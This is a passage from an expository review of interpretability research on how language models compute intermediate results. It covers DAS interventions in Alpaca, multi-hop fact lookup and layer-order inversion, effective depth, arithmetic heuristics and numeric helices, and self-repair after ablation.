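| Task | Unmodified accuracy | Only the 28 neurons active in that MLP | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
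| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the four tasks. But accuracy without them stayed well above chance, so some information about the answer must reach the output in other ways. When only these neurons were active, most of the new errors on addition problems involved large numbers, which suggests that the set is missing some neurons with long periods.

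Steering experiments point to a similar gap. The researchers tried to make Llama use a sum $n'$ of their choice by moving its state to the corresponding position on each circle. If $r_T$ is the original distance from the center of the circle with period $T$, the new position was

$$\left(\alpha\, r_T \cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\; \alpha\, r_T \sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right), \qquad \alpha = 10 .$$

Llama then tended to give the answer that matched $n'$, even though the researchers had located the circles using only addition problems. But the factor of 10 made the circles ten times their natural size, and a change at normal size should have been enough if these circles alone determined the answer. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". In a footnote, Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

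The DAS swaps replaced the answer without enlarging it and succeeded in 85% to 98% of cases, so the directions that DAS found must contain something that the fitted circles miss. The evidence that the MLP produces a usable sum is stronger than the evidence that these circles fully describe that sum.

### True-or-false variables in Alpaca

In an earlier experiment, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, tested whether a general-purpose language model follows a written algorithm. Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, had to say whether a price fell within a given range, such as $3.50 within $1.30 to $8.55. It was right 85% of the time. Four causal models solve the task perfectly, and the researchers ran boundless DAS on each:

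| What the intermediate variables represent | Best IIA | Approximate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself, as a pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two models with true-or-false variables scored at least as high as Alpaca's accuracy on the task. The other two did little better than the random-direction baseline. A flexible search can also find apparent structure by accident. In a network with random weights that could not do the task, boundless DAS still scored up to 0.69, about as high as the two unsuccessful models scored in Alpaca.

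Wu and colleagues therefore checked whether their alignments also worked in new settings. In the random network, IIA fell to zero. In Alpaca, an alignment learned with the range $5.49 to $8.49 worked equally well for $2.51 to $5.51, with an IIA of about 0.95. Alignments also worked when they put an irrelevant sentence before the question, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". Even on 1,000 questions that Alpaca answered wrongly, IIA reached 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca was using much the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer.

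This is good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each limit, but weaker evidence that it stores the results as true or false. Suppose the base input has a price of $1.50 and a range of $2.50 to $7.50, and the source input has a price of $9.50 and a range of $3.50 to $8.50. If the network stores whether the price is above the lower limit, moving that value from the source into the base changes the answer to "Yes". The swap gives the same answer if the network instead stores how far the price is above the limit ($6.00 in the source) and later layers check only whether that number is positive. To distinguish these possibilities with a yes-or-no task, a researcher also has to look at partial swaps or the stored values themselves.

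The experiment also provides little evidence about timing, because the researchers tested only seven layers, from 0 to 30 in intervals of five. The comparisons appeared to be complete around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and the network later copied the results to the last position. Since the previous layer tested was layer 5, the network could have made the comparisons in a single layer or gradually over several.

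Wu and colleagues note that a failed search doesn't prove a variable is absent, since the network might represent it in a form that DAS cannot find.

### How the scale of measurement changes the answer

The experiments differ in where and how often they measure the network, as well as in the model and the task:

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Add three numbers | Add two numbers, then convert the sum if necessary | Compare a price with two limits |
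| Layers tested | All 12 | All 32, twice in each | 7 of 32 |
| Positions searched | All together | Last one only | One at a time |
| Transition | Gradual, between layers 4 and 11 | Mostly within one MLP | Complete around layer 10, speed unknown |

If Pîslar and colleagues had tested only layers 4 and 11, they would have found three separate numbers at layer 4 and their total at layer 11, and GPT-2 small would have appeared to add all three in a single step. Measurements at more positions and sublayers, on the other hand, might show that its gradual transition is made up of sharper ones. For example, the network could finish X + Y in one layer at the second plus sign, then add Z several layers later at another position.

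The description of Llama's computation changes with the scale. Across layers 15 to 25, Llama works in sequence, bringing the offset and the month together at the last position, adding them, and then converting the sum into a month. Layer 18, taken as a whole, performs one addition with a clear before and after. Within that layer, the neurons compute many partial sums at the same time, each ambiguous on its own.

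These descriptions are compatible. One causal model can treat 14 as a single value of P, while another divides it into a position on each of six circles. The two-line algorithm for months roughly describes what the MLP in layer 18 passes on to later layers, but it would be wrong as an account of how the MLP computes 14, because no neuron or cluster performs the addition by itself.

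## Do intermediate results appear in the order the algorithm requires?

A network can add three numbers in any order, so no particular partial sum has to come first. Questions that chain facts leave less freedom. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the obvious algorithm finds out who performed the song "Imagine" (John Lennon), then looks up that person's spouse (Yoko Ono):

$$B = \text{performer}(\text{Imagine}), \qquad O = \text{spouse}(B) .$$

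B is the bridge entity, the unstated middle answer. A network that follows this algorithm must have B at an earlier layer than O. In a longer chain, each link should take effect at a later layer than the one before. Researchers have tested this mainly by reading names out of the residual stream at each layer.

### Lennon first, then Ono

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) generated 82,020 two-link questions from the Wikidata database and tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families. To rule out lucky guesses, they dropped any question a model could still answer after they deleted the song or the words "the performer of".

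The researchers used Patchscopes, a method that makes a model describe one of its own vectors in words, to read the models' internal states. They ran the model on the question and copied its vector at one token position after one layer. They then ran it on a second text, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn and ends with the placeholder "x". They replaced the vector at "x" with the copied one, and the model continued the pattern by naming something and describing it. If it wrote about John Lennon, they concluded that the copied vector encoded Lennon. They tried every layer as the source and every layer as the destination, sampled three continuations each time, and recorded the first source layer that produced the name.

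They did this at the last token of the subject ("Imagine") and at the last token of the whole question. These are the average first layers for questions the models answered correctly:

| Model | Layers | Bridge, at the subject | Bridge, at the last token | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
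| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge became readable at the subject several layers before the answer became readable at the end of the question. Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing from the subject to the last token, partly by blocking attention between the two positions for seven layers at a time. At least one of their methods detected this transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that the models resolve the first link at the subject, send the result to the last token, and resolve the second link there.

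The readings at the last token fit this account less well. If Lennon's name arrives there and the network then looks up the spouse, the bridge should be readable before the answer. In three of the six models, the answer is readable first on average. But the two averages cover different sets of questions, because Patchscopes decoded the bridge at the last token in only 34% to 75% of cases and the answer in 71% to 86%. The network could also have passed on Lennon's identity in a form that Patchscopes cannot decode.

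An experiment on failures further supports the account. The researchers took questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position and let the model continue, so it went through some of its layers twice. This technique, back-patching, produced the correct answer for 32% to 66% of the questions, depending on the model and the position. A second pass would help if the model finishes the first link too late, because the remaining layers may lack the fact needed for the second link. But a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. The percentages therefore measure how often at least one pair works, and any single pair may work much less often.

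### When the network has to store a fact twice

A network trained on invented facts allows a cleaner test, because nothing in the wording hints at the answer. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 random relations. The training data contained all 40,000 of these links as single facts, along with many of the two-link facts that follow from them. Each two-link question consisted of an entity and two relations, with one token for each.

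The network fit its training data after about 14,000 steps, but by then its accuracy on new two-link questions had not exceeded 9.2%. It became almost perfect on them only after about 50 times as much training. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

The resulting network closely matches the two-line algorithm. After layer 5, the position of the first relation holds the bridge, and later layers use it to look up the second fact. Wang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions on the layer-5 state, using source inputs with a different first relation.

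They repeated these measurements throughout training. When grokking began, the bridge was already readable at layer 5 but had very little effect on the answer, probably because the network had memorized most of the two-link facts directly. A researcher who only read out names would have found the bridge in the right place at the right layer, but would have missed how little the network used it. By contrast, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a transformer that reuses the same weights in successive layers followed the same path as a grokked network even without grokking, on questions that resembled its training data.

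The sequential account also predicts when a network should fail to combine facts. If lower layers resolve the first link in a chain and upper layers the second, a fact that can serve as either link has to be stored in both places. Wang and colleagues showed the network 5% of the single facts only on their own, never as part of a chain. The network learned these facts but could not combine them, even after two million training steps. Their explanation is that nothing in training pushed the upper layers to store these facts. This failure is better evidence for ordered lookup than a readout is, because a network that could apply any fact at any layer should not fail in this way.

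### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

A large language model can use the sequential route and a direct one at the same time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million features that are easier to interpret take the place of the MLP neurons, and traced which features influenced which others. One path led from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". Another path led to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

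They then tested the sequential path in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that lead the model to name a capital. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The bridge therefore affects the answer, as the algorithm requires. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the direct path, which bypasses the bridge. The researchers suppressed groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values, and an intervention that strong may overpower a direct path that normally contributes a good deal. The experiment also doesn't show whether "Texas" was complete before the model began to use it. Lindsey and colleagues add that their method gives satisfying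 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from the successes.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, argue that the evidence for ordered lookup depends on the use of two-link questions. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two, three and four links from MQuAKE, a dataset that lists every intermediate answer. They tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, on questions for which the model got both the whole chain and every separate link right. The average first layers were:

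| Links | Llama 3 8B: first bridge, at the subject | Llama 3 8B: answer, at the last token | GPT-J: first bridge, at the subject | GPT-J: answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

On four-link questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at layer 4.24 on average, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They found no inversion on two-link questions, which would explain why earlier studies missed it.

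The pattern is less general than the name suggests. The answer came before the first bridge in only one case in the table, Llama 3 on four-link questions. On three-link questions, both models' answers came before the second bridge became readable at the subject, though by only 0.19 layers in GPT-J. On GPT-J's four-link questions, of which there were only 42, the answer came after all three bridges.

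For Llama 3, the researchers also compared the two layers within each question where Patchscopes found both the first bridge and the answer. The answer appeared at a strictly earlier layer than the bridge in 37% of two-link questions, even though the average layers for those questions are in the expected order. The same happened in 46% of three-link questions and 70% of four-link questions. The four-link figure covers 116 of the 275 questions, because Patchscopes missed at least one of the two names in the rest.

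### What an early reading can mean

Patchscopes can find a name by chance. With 32 destination layers and three continuations for each, every source layer has 96 chances to produce it. If each continuation had a 1% chance of mentioning a common name for unrelated reasons, and the continuations were independent, the name would turn up at a given source layer with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{96} \approx 62\% .$$

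Recording the first layer where the name appears makes this worse, because a single accidental match in an early layer determines the result. An answer such as a well-known country or city would therefore tend to appear earlier than an obscure bridge entity.

Because continuations from early layers are noisy, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of continuations least similar to the question, either across the whole dataset or separately for each question. The inversion in Llama 3's four-link questions remained under both filters. However, the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 and 0.78, and a gap of 0.17 layers is weak evidence about the order of a computation.

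Patchscopes may also complete a lookup that the network had not yet performed. A vector copied from layer 4 and inserted into an early layer passes through many more layers before the model produces output. If the vector encodes "the spouse of Lennon", those layers could turn it into "Yoko Ono". Back-patching shows that this can happen, since running a vector through earlier layers again sometimes yields an answer the model had failed to reach. The first layer at which Patchscopes finds an answer may therefore be the first layer whose vector contains enough information for the model to work it out.

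The two readings in an inversion also come from different token positions, but the order of their layers is still informative. In each layer, a token can receive only what other positions contained after the previous layer. If the bridge first forms at the subject in layer 5, it cannot have produced an answer already present at the last token in layer 4. The bridge could still have formed earlier, either at a position between the two, where the researchers did not look, or at the subject in a form that Patchscopes missed.

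Finally, an early answer may be a guess. If a four-link question ends by asking for a continent, "Europe" might be readable at the last token before the network has worked through any of the chain, and it might also be correct. Gupta and colleagues found that the later layers of Pythia 6.9B replaced about 80% of its top predictions from the first layer. In multiple-choice tasks, the models they studied first raised all the valid options to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the layers, and selected one later. A first-appearance measure does not distinguish a provisional candidate from a settled answer. To separate the two, Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time a token crossed a given rank, which would be a useful check for inversions.

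### Whether the early answer has any effect

To test whether the early states affect the answer, Liu and colleagues ran each question a second time with random noise added to the subject's embedding. They copied one state at a time from the noisy run into the normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer dropped. The runs differ only in the subject's embedding, so the drop reflects how much the answer depends on information about the subject in that state.

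In GPT-J, early-layer states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject, and their effect grew with the number of links. In Llama 3, they mattered much less than those at the subject. Llama 3 therefore showed the clearest inversion but relied less on these states than GPT-J did. The intervention replaces everything a state contains about the subject, so even GPT-J's results don't show that an early answer caused the effect. A stricter test would replace only the directions that encode the answer.

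Liu and colleagues propose a recall-and-extract account instead of ordered lookup. Early MLPs recall many facts related to the words so far, including facts from later in the chain, each with some probability. Attention in deeper layers then selects the ones relevant to the answer. They write the probability of an answer $O$ to a question $x$ as a sum over routes $\pi$:

$$P(O \mid x) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid x)\, P(O \mid \pi, x) .$$

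One route follows the chain link by link, and another recalls the answer directly. The direct route would bias the final choice, as an intuition does, and the bias would be stronger in weaker models and on longer chains.

This fits the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku and explains why the order can vary from question to question. But the equation holds for any complete set of mutually exclusive routes, whatever a network does. The account allows both the expected order and an inversion, so observing either one doesn't test it. It would become testable if researchers could predict from the question alone which route a model will take, then block that route. Liu and colleagues describe the intuition-like signal as a hypothesis.

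### Questions without shortcuts

A model can most easily learn to go directly from the subject to the answer when the two often occur together in its training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in any of them. They also dropped questions that a model could answer from part of the wording. In an older dataset of chained questions about celebrities, 85% of the subject and answer pairs appeared together in at least one document from a single public collection.

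Yang and colleagues argue that the questions in *Hopping Too Late* still allowed direct associations of this kind, although Biran and colleagues had tried to detect them with prompts such as "The spouse of Imagine is". *Layer-Order Inversion* selects cases where the model answers the chain and every link correctly, but a model can do this while also knowing a direct association.

Removing shortcuts lowered the success rate to about a third of its level on comparable questions that allowed them. The rate counts only questions for which the model knew both facts and gave the answer without writing out the middle step. Among 41 models available in 2024, the results depended heavily on the type of bridge:

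| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall rates are low mainly because the bridge is a year in about 96% of the questions, as in "the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year X was born". When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its overall rate rose to 92.8%.

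So these models could combine two facts internally without a learned association between the ends of the chain, at least when the bridge was a country. Consistent with this, Patchscopes found the bridge in Mistral 7B more often for countries than for years. The researchers also followed OLMo 7B, whose complete training data are public, through its training. It eventually answered 13 of 110 suitable questions, and for 12 of them it learned the separate facts before it could combine them, although it had never seen the subject and the answer together.

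These results suggest that models use the bridge to reach the answer when no direct route is available. They don't show how models answer ordinary questions, where both routes may be available. Yang and colleagues also did not test chains of three or four links, where inversions are most common. Repeating the inversion analysis on longer chains without shortcuts would show whether early answers depend on learned associations.

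### Do longer chains use later layers?

If each link needs its own stretch of layers, a four-link question should use more layers than a two-link question. Researchers can test this without reading out any names. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* tested it in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models with several kinds of intervention.

In one, the researchers skipped a layer $s$ and measured how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed. With $\delta_l$ for what layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream and $\bar\delta_l$ for what it adds after the skip, the relative change is

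$$\frac{\lVert \delta_l - \bar\delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \delta_l \rVert} .$$

In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Layers in the second half still mattered for the next token, but they seemed to refine its probabilities largely independently of each other. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences, where skipping later layers usually had a minor effect on the remaining computation.

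Another intervention, residual erasure, replaces the vector at one token with an average vector to find the last layer where the network still needs that token's information. In an arithmetic problem with several operations, the numbers all mattered until about the middle of the network, then all stopped mattering at the same point. If the network did the operations in order, it should have needed the later numbers until later layers.

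To compare many problems, the researchers combined the effects of skipping each layer into a depth score. If $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, the score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l} .$$

It did not rise with the number of links in MQuAKE or with the difficulty of problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The researchers concluded that the models use a fixed amount of computation and don't build solutions from intermediate results.

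The evidence from two-link questions doesn't fully support that conclusion. In the six models that Biran and colleagues tested, the answer first became readable between 38% and 51% of the way through the network, so both links could fit into roughly the first half, before the layers that only refine the prediction. The depth score could also miss the second link, because it measures effects only on later token positions. If the model looks up the answer at the last token of the question, the result goes directly into the output, and skipping that lookup might not affect any later position.

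A depth score that is a weighted average of layers can stay the same when the number of steps grows. If a two-link question depends equally on layers 10 and 30, and a three-link question depends equally on layers 10, 20 and 30, both have a depth score of 20. We can use the score to detect a shift toward later layers, but not an extra step in between.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar negative result with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated the layer at which each model stops composing new features and starts refining its prediction. The relative depth of this layer was similar whether the model was completing everyday sentences, solving grade-school mathematics or solving competition problems. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth per token than the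 models they came from. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are unstable. In one 28-layer model, a single measure put the transition at layer 20 for everyday sentences, layer 1 for grade-school mathematics and layer 24 for competition problems.

### Evidence that depth can vary with the problem

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) replied with a more controlled task. The models were given short stories about family relationships and had to name the relationship between two people, which required combining 2 to 10 links. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to complete the whole computation before writing anything.

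The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output operation to the last token's vector at each layer. In most small models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length. In several of the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains. The sequential hypothesis predicts this difference, but a graded computation could also produce it. If evidence for the right answer builds up through the same layers in every case, but faster for easier questions, the right answer will reach the top of the ranking sooner for those questions.

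Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original vector at a single position and layer to locate the information. Models generally combined information over more layers when the chain was longer, by starting earlier. A measure that detects only a shift toward later layers would miss this, or might even count it as a decrease in depth.

Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. For facts whose answers have three tokens, Pythia 6.9B needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. This doesn't contradict the flat depth scores, because difficulty here means how hard a word is to predict from the text so far. For example, "City" is easy to predict after "New York", however many facts the model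 needed to work out the answer.

Training seems to affect whether a model uses more layers when a computation has more steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* trained much smaller models from scratch on arithmetic, and all of them used more layers for later steps of a computation. The effect was strongest in a design that reuses the same weights across layers, and in models that were not also trained to predict the question. These findings come from inspecting four examples, so they are preliminary, but they contradict the idea that transformers always use a fixed depth.

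Fine-tuning has given mixed results. When the same researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the model appeared to use more of its depth, but individual examples showed that the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. Curth and colleagues found a clearer change when they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories. After less constrained training, which did not preserve general language ability, the models started combining information earlier for longer chains and reached plausible answers sooner for short ones. Training that preserved this ability produced only the first of these changes.

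## Does an answer depend on one intermediate result or on many?

The two-line algorithm for X + Y + Z computes P = X + Y, then adds Z. If a network follows it, changing P should change the answer by the same amount, and removing P should make most answers wrong. Researchers remove a quantity by ablation, which means setting the output of part of the network to zero, to its average, or to its value on an unrelated input. If an ablation fixed P at its average value of 11, the network would output Z + 11 for every input, which is correct only for the 10% of inputs where X + Y is 11.

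Ablating one component of a language model often does much less damage than it would if the answer depended on that component alone. Many components may each contribute a little to the answer, or later components may compensate for the loss.

### Arithmetic from many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama 3 8B that answer prompts such as "226−68=". They ran interchange interventions on one attention head or MLP at a time, with source prompts such as "21+17=", and measured how far the probabilities moved toward the source's answer. This gave them a circuit, a set of components that matter for the task. When they replaced the outputs of all components outside the circuit with their averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

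Few attention heads mattered, and six were enough for addition. Three of these copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position. A probe could read the answer at that position with high accuracy from layer 16 on, so the MLPs in the second half of the network seem to produce it. About 200 neurons in each of those MLPs, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough for arithmetic.

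The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. Most of the plots showed simple patterns, which they called heuristics:

| Kind of heuristic | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The tens digit of the result is 6 |
| Equal numbers | Both numbers are the same (in subtraction, this favors 0) |
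| Several results, in division only | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic, counting a match when at least 60% of the prompts that most activated a neuron fit the heuristic. The researchers identified the kinds of heuristic by inspecting the plots, and they acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the network.

Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and mostly provide information for later layers. Others directly raise the scores of certain answers. If neuron $n$ has activity $a_n$ and adds its fixed vector $v_n$ to the residual stream, and $u_t$ is the direction that the output operation uses to score token $t$, the neurons together add approximately

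$$s_t = \sum_n a_n\,(v_n \cdot u_t)$$

to the score of $t$.

Take 187 + 67 = 254. One of the neurons in the study, in layer 31, is active when the result is between about 240 and 270, and it raises the scores of answers in the 250s most. Suppose, as a simplification, that the network has this rule and four others like it, and that each adds one point to every answer that fits:

| Rule | 254 | 244 | 255 | 154 | 954 |
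|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 240 and 270 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last digit is 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No single rule picks out 254, but it is the only number below 1,000 that fits all five. If we remove the last-digit rule, 254 still has the highest score, with four points to the runner-up's three. If we remove the range rule, it ties with 954. The network does not store 254 anywhere before it adds up the scores, so there is no single value for an interchange intervention to swap.

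When Nikankin and colleagues ablated one heuristic by setting all its neurons to zero, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and generally fell less on other prompts. They then chose neurons for each prompt separately, from all the heuristics that applied to it. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that did apply brought accuracy close to zero.

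The researchers also compared 50 prompts that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristics applied to the prompts it got wrong, although the researchers had suspected that too few did. The neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score on those prompts, which suggests that the errors come from weak support for the right number.

### Numbers on a helix

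A competing account gives the sum a single representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the vector for a number $a$ is approximately

$$h_a = C\left[\,a,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \dots,\; \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\; \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top},$$

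with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix $C$ is fitted to the data. The first entry adds a line to circles like those found in Llama's addition neurons. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the researchers use the same word for the version with four circles.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the model was run on a sum with the wrong first number, and a vector for the right number was then inserted. At the most effective layer, the actual vector raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the nine-term helix and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Erasing the helix from the network's state did about as much damage as erasing the whole vector. So for the numbers being added, the helix comes close to meeting both predictions about a single variable.

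Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, like moving a clock hand forward. For 36 + 59, the position on the circle with period 10 starts at 6 and moves forward 9 to reach 5. On the circle with period 100, it ends at 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and the MLPs from layer 19 on turn it into an answer.

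The rotation is the weak point of the explanation because the researchers could not isolate it in the network. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and the researchers suggest that rotation may be one method among several. GPT-J builds the sum over several MLPs, whereas the addition neurons found in Llama 3.1 8B build most of it in a single MLP.

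### Rough size and last digit

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the two routes from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also studied how that model adds. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), they describe one path that estimates the size of the result and a separate path that finds its last digit.

Suppose the first path places 36 + 59 somewhere from 88 to 97, and the second determines that the last digit is 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the answer must be 95. Neither path contains the whole sum, and neither needs the other's result. If a researcher changed the last digit to 2 and left the estimate alone, the answer would become 92, but only someone who knew about both paths could predict that.

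*Modular Arithmetic* describes a similar division in a range of other models, where distinct sets of MLP neurons produce the digits of the result independently and in parallel. A person adding on paper finishes the units and then carries. The tens digit of 36 + 59 still depends on whether 6 + 9 reaches 10, but neurons can compute that from the two input numbers without first computing the units digit.

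In each of these accounts, the network computes several incomplete descriptions of the sum in parallel, and only their combination determines the answer. The heuristic neurons may even take their input from the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to the most important neurons in GPT-J rise and fall with the two numbers and their sum, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to one point on the circle with period 10 would look like a last-digit heuristic, and one that responds to a stretch of the line would look like a range heuristic.

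The accounts differ on whether the network computes the whole sum before it starts choosing an answer. In the rotation account, the helix for the sum is a complicated intermediate variable that the later MLPs use. In the bag-of-heuristics account, the sum is formed only in the output scores. A bypass test could help decide between them by holding the helix for the sum fixed after layer 18 of GPT-J, changing the two numbers, and checking whether the answer changes. Published replacement experiments show that this helix strongly affects the answer, but other heuristics could still contribute.

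The studies also tested GPT-J under different conditions. One included instructions in the prompt and used numbers below 100, and the model answered 80.5% of the sums correctly. Nikankin and colleagues gave no instructions and used numbers up to 300, and it answered only 23% correctly. Both groups ran their interventions on problems the model got right, so they may have examined rather different sets of sums.

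### Can a set of heuristics be an algorithm?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into two groups, one that finds algorithms and one that finds heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues belong to the second group. They conclude that the models use heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or simple memorization.

But "apply every rule, add up the points and choose the highest total" is a procedure, and one could write it as a causal model with a few thousand variables. The procedure could even be exact. The remainders left by dividing a whole number by 5, 7, 8 and 9 identify it among the numbers below 2,520. A network with one rule for each possible remainder would need only 5 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 29 rules. The right answer would always get four points, and every other number in that range would get at most three.

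Using many rules doesn't make a method unreliable. The network's rules are heuristics because they have gaps and a limited scope. For example, a neuron for even numbers fails to respond to some of them, and a rule that favors results between 240 and 270 is useless outside that range, whereas column addition works for numbers of any length. Changing the form of a sum can also cause problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites a finding that the attention connections carrying numbers to the last position in plain sums are not enough for word problems and code.

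The main consequence for the step-by-step picture is that its assumption of few variables fails. Whether the variables take discrete values is a separate question. A rule such as "the result is even" has a yes-or-no answer, even though the neurons that implement it vary in strength and the total score is graded.

### When later layers make up for a loss

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". Some attention heads copy "Anna" to the output. When researchers ablated those heads, other heads, now known as backup heads, began copying the name instead.

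McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar with whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

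If nothing else in the network changed, the score should fall by about the direct effect, but it usually fell by less. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. Researchers had suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this compensation, but this model was trained without it.

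Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text. With $\Delta s$ for the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta D$ for the change in the head's direct effect, they defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta s - \Delta D .$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is the remaining 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in the later layers of many models, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the score rose after the ablation. They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

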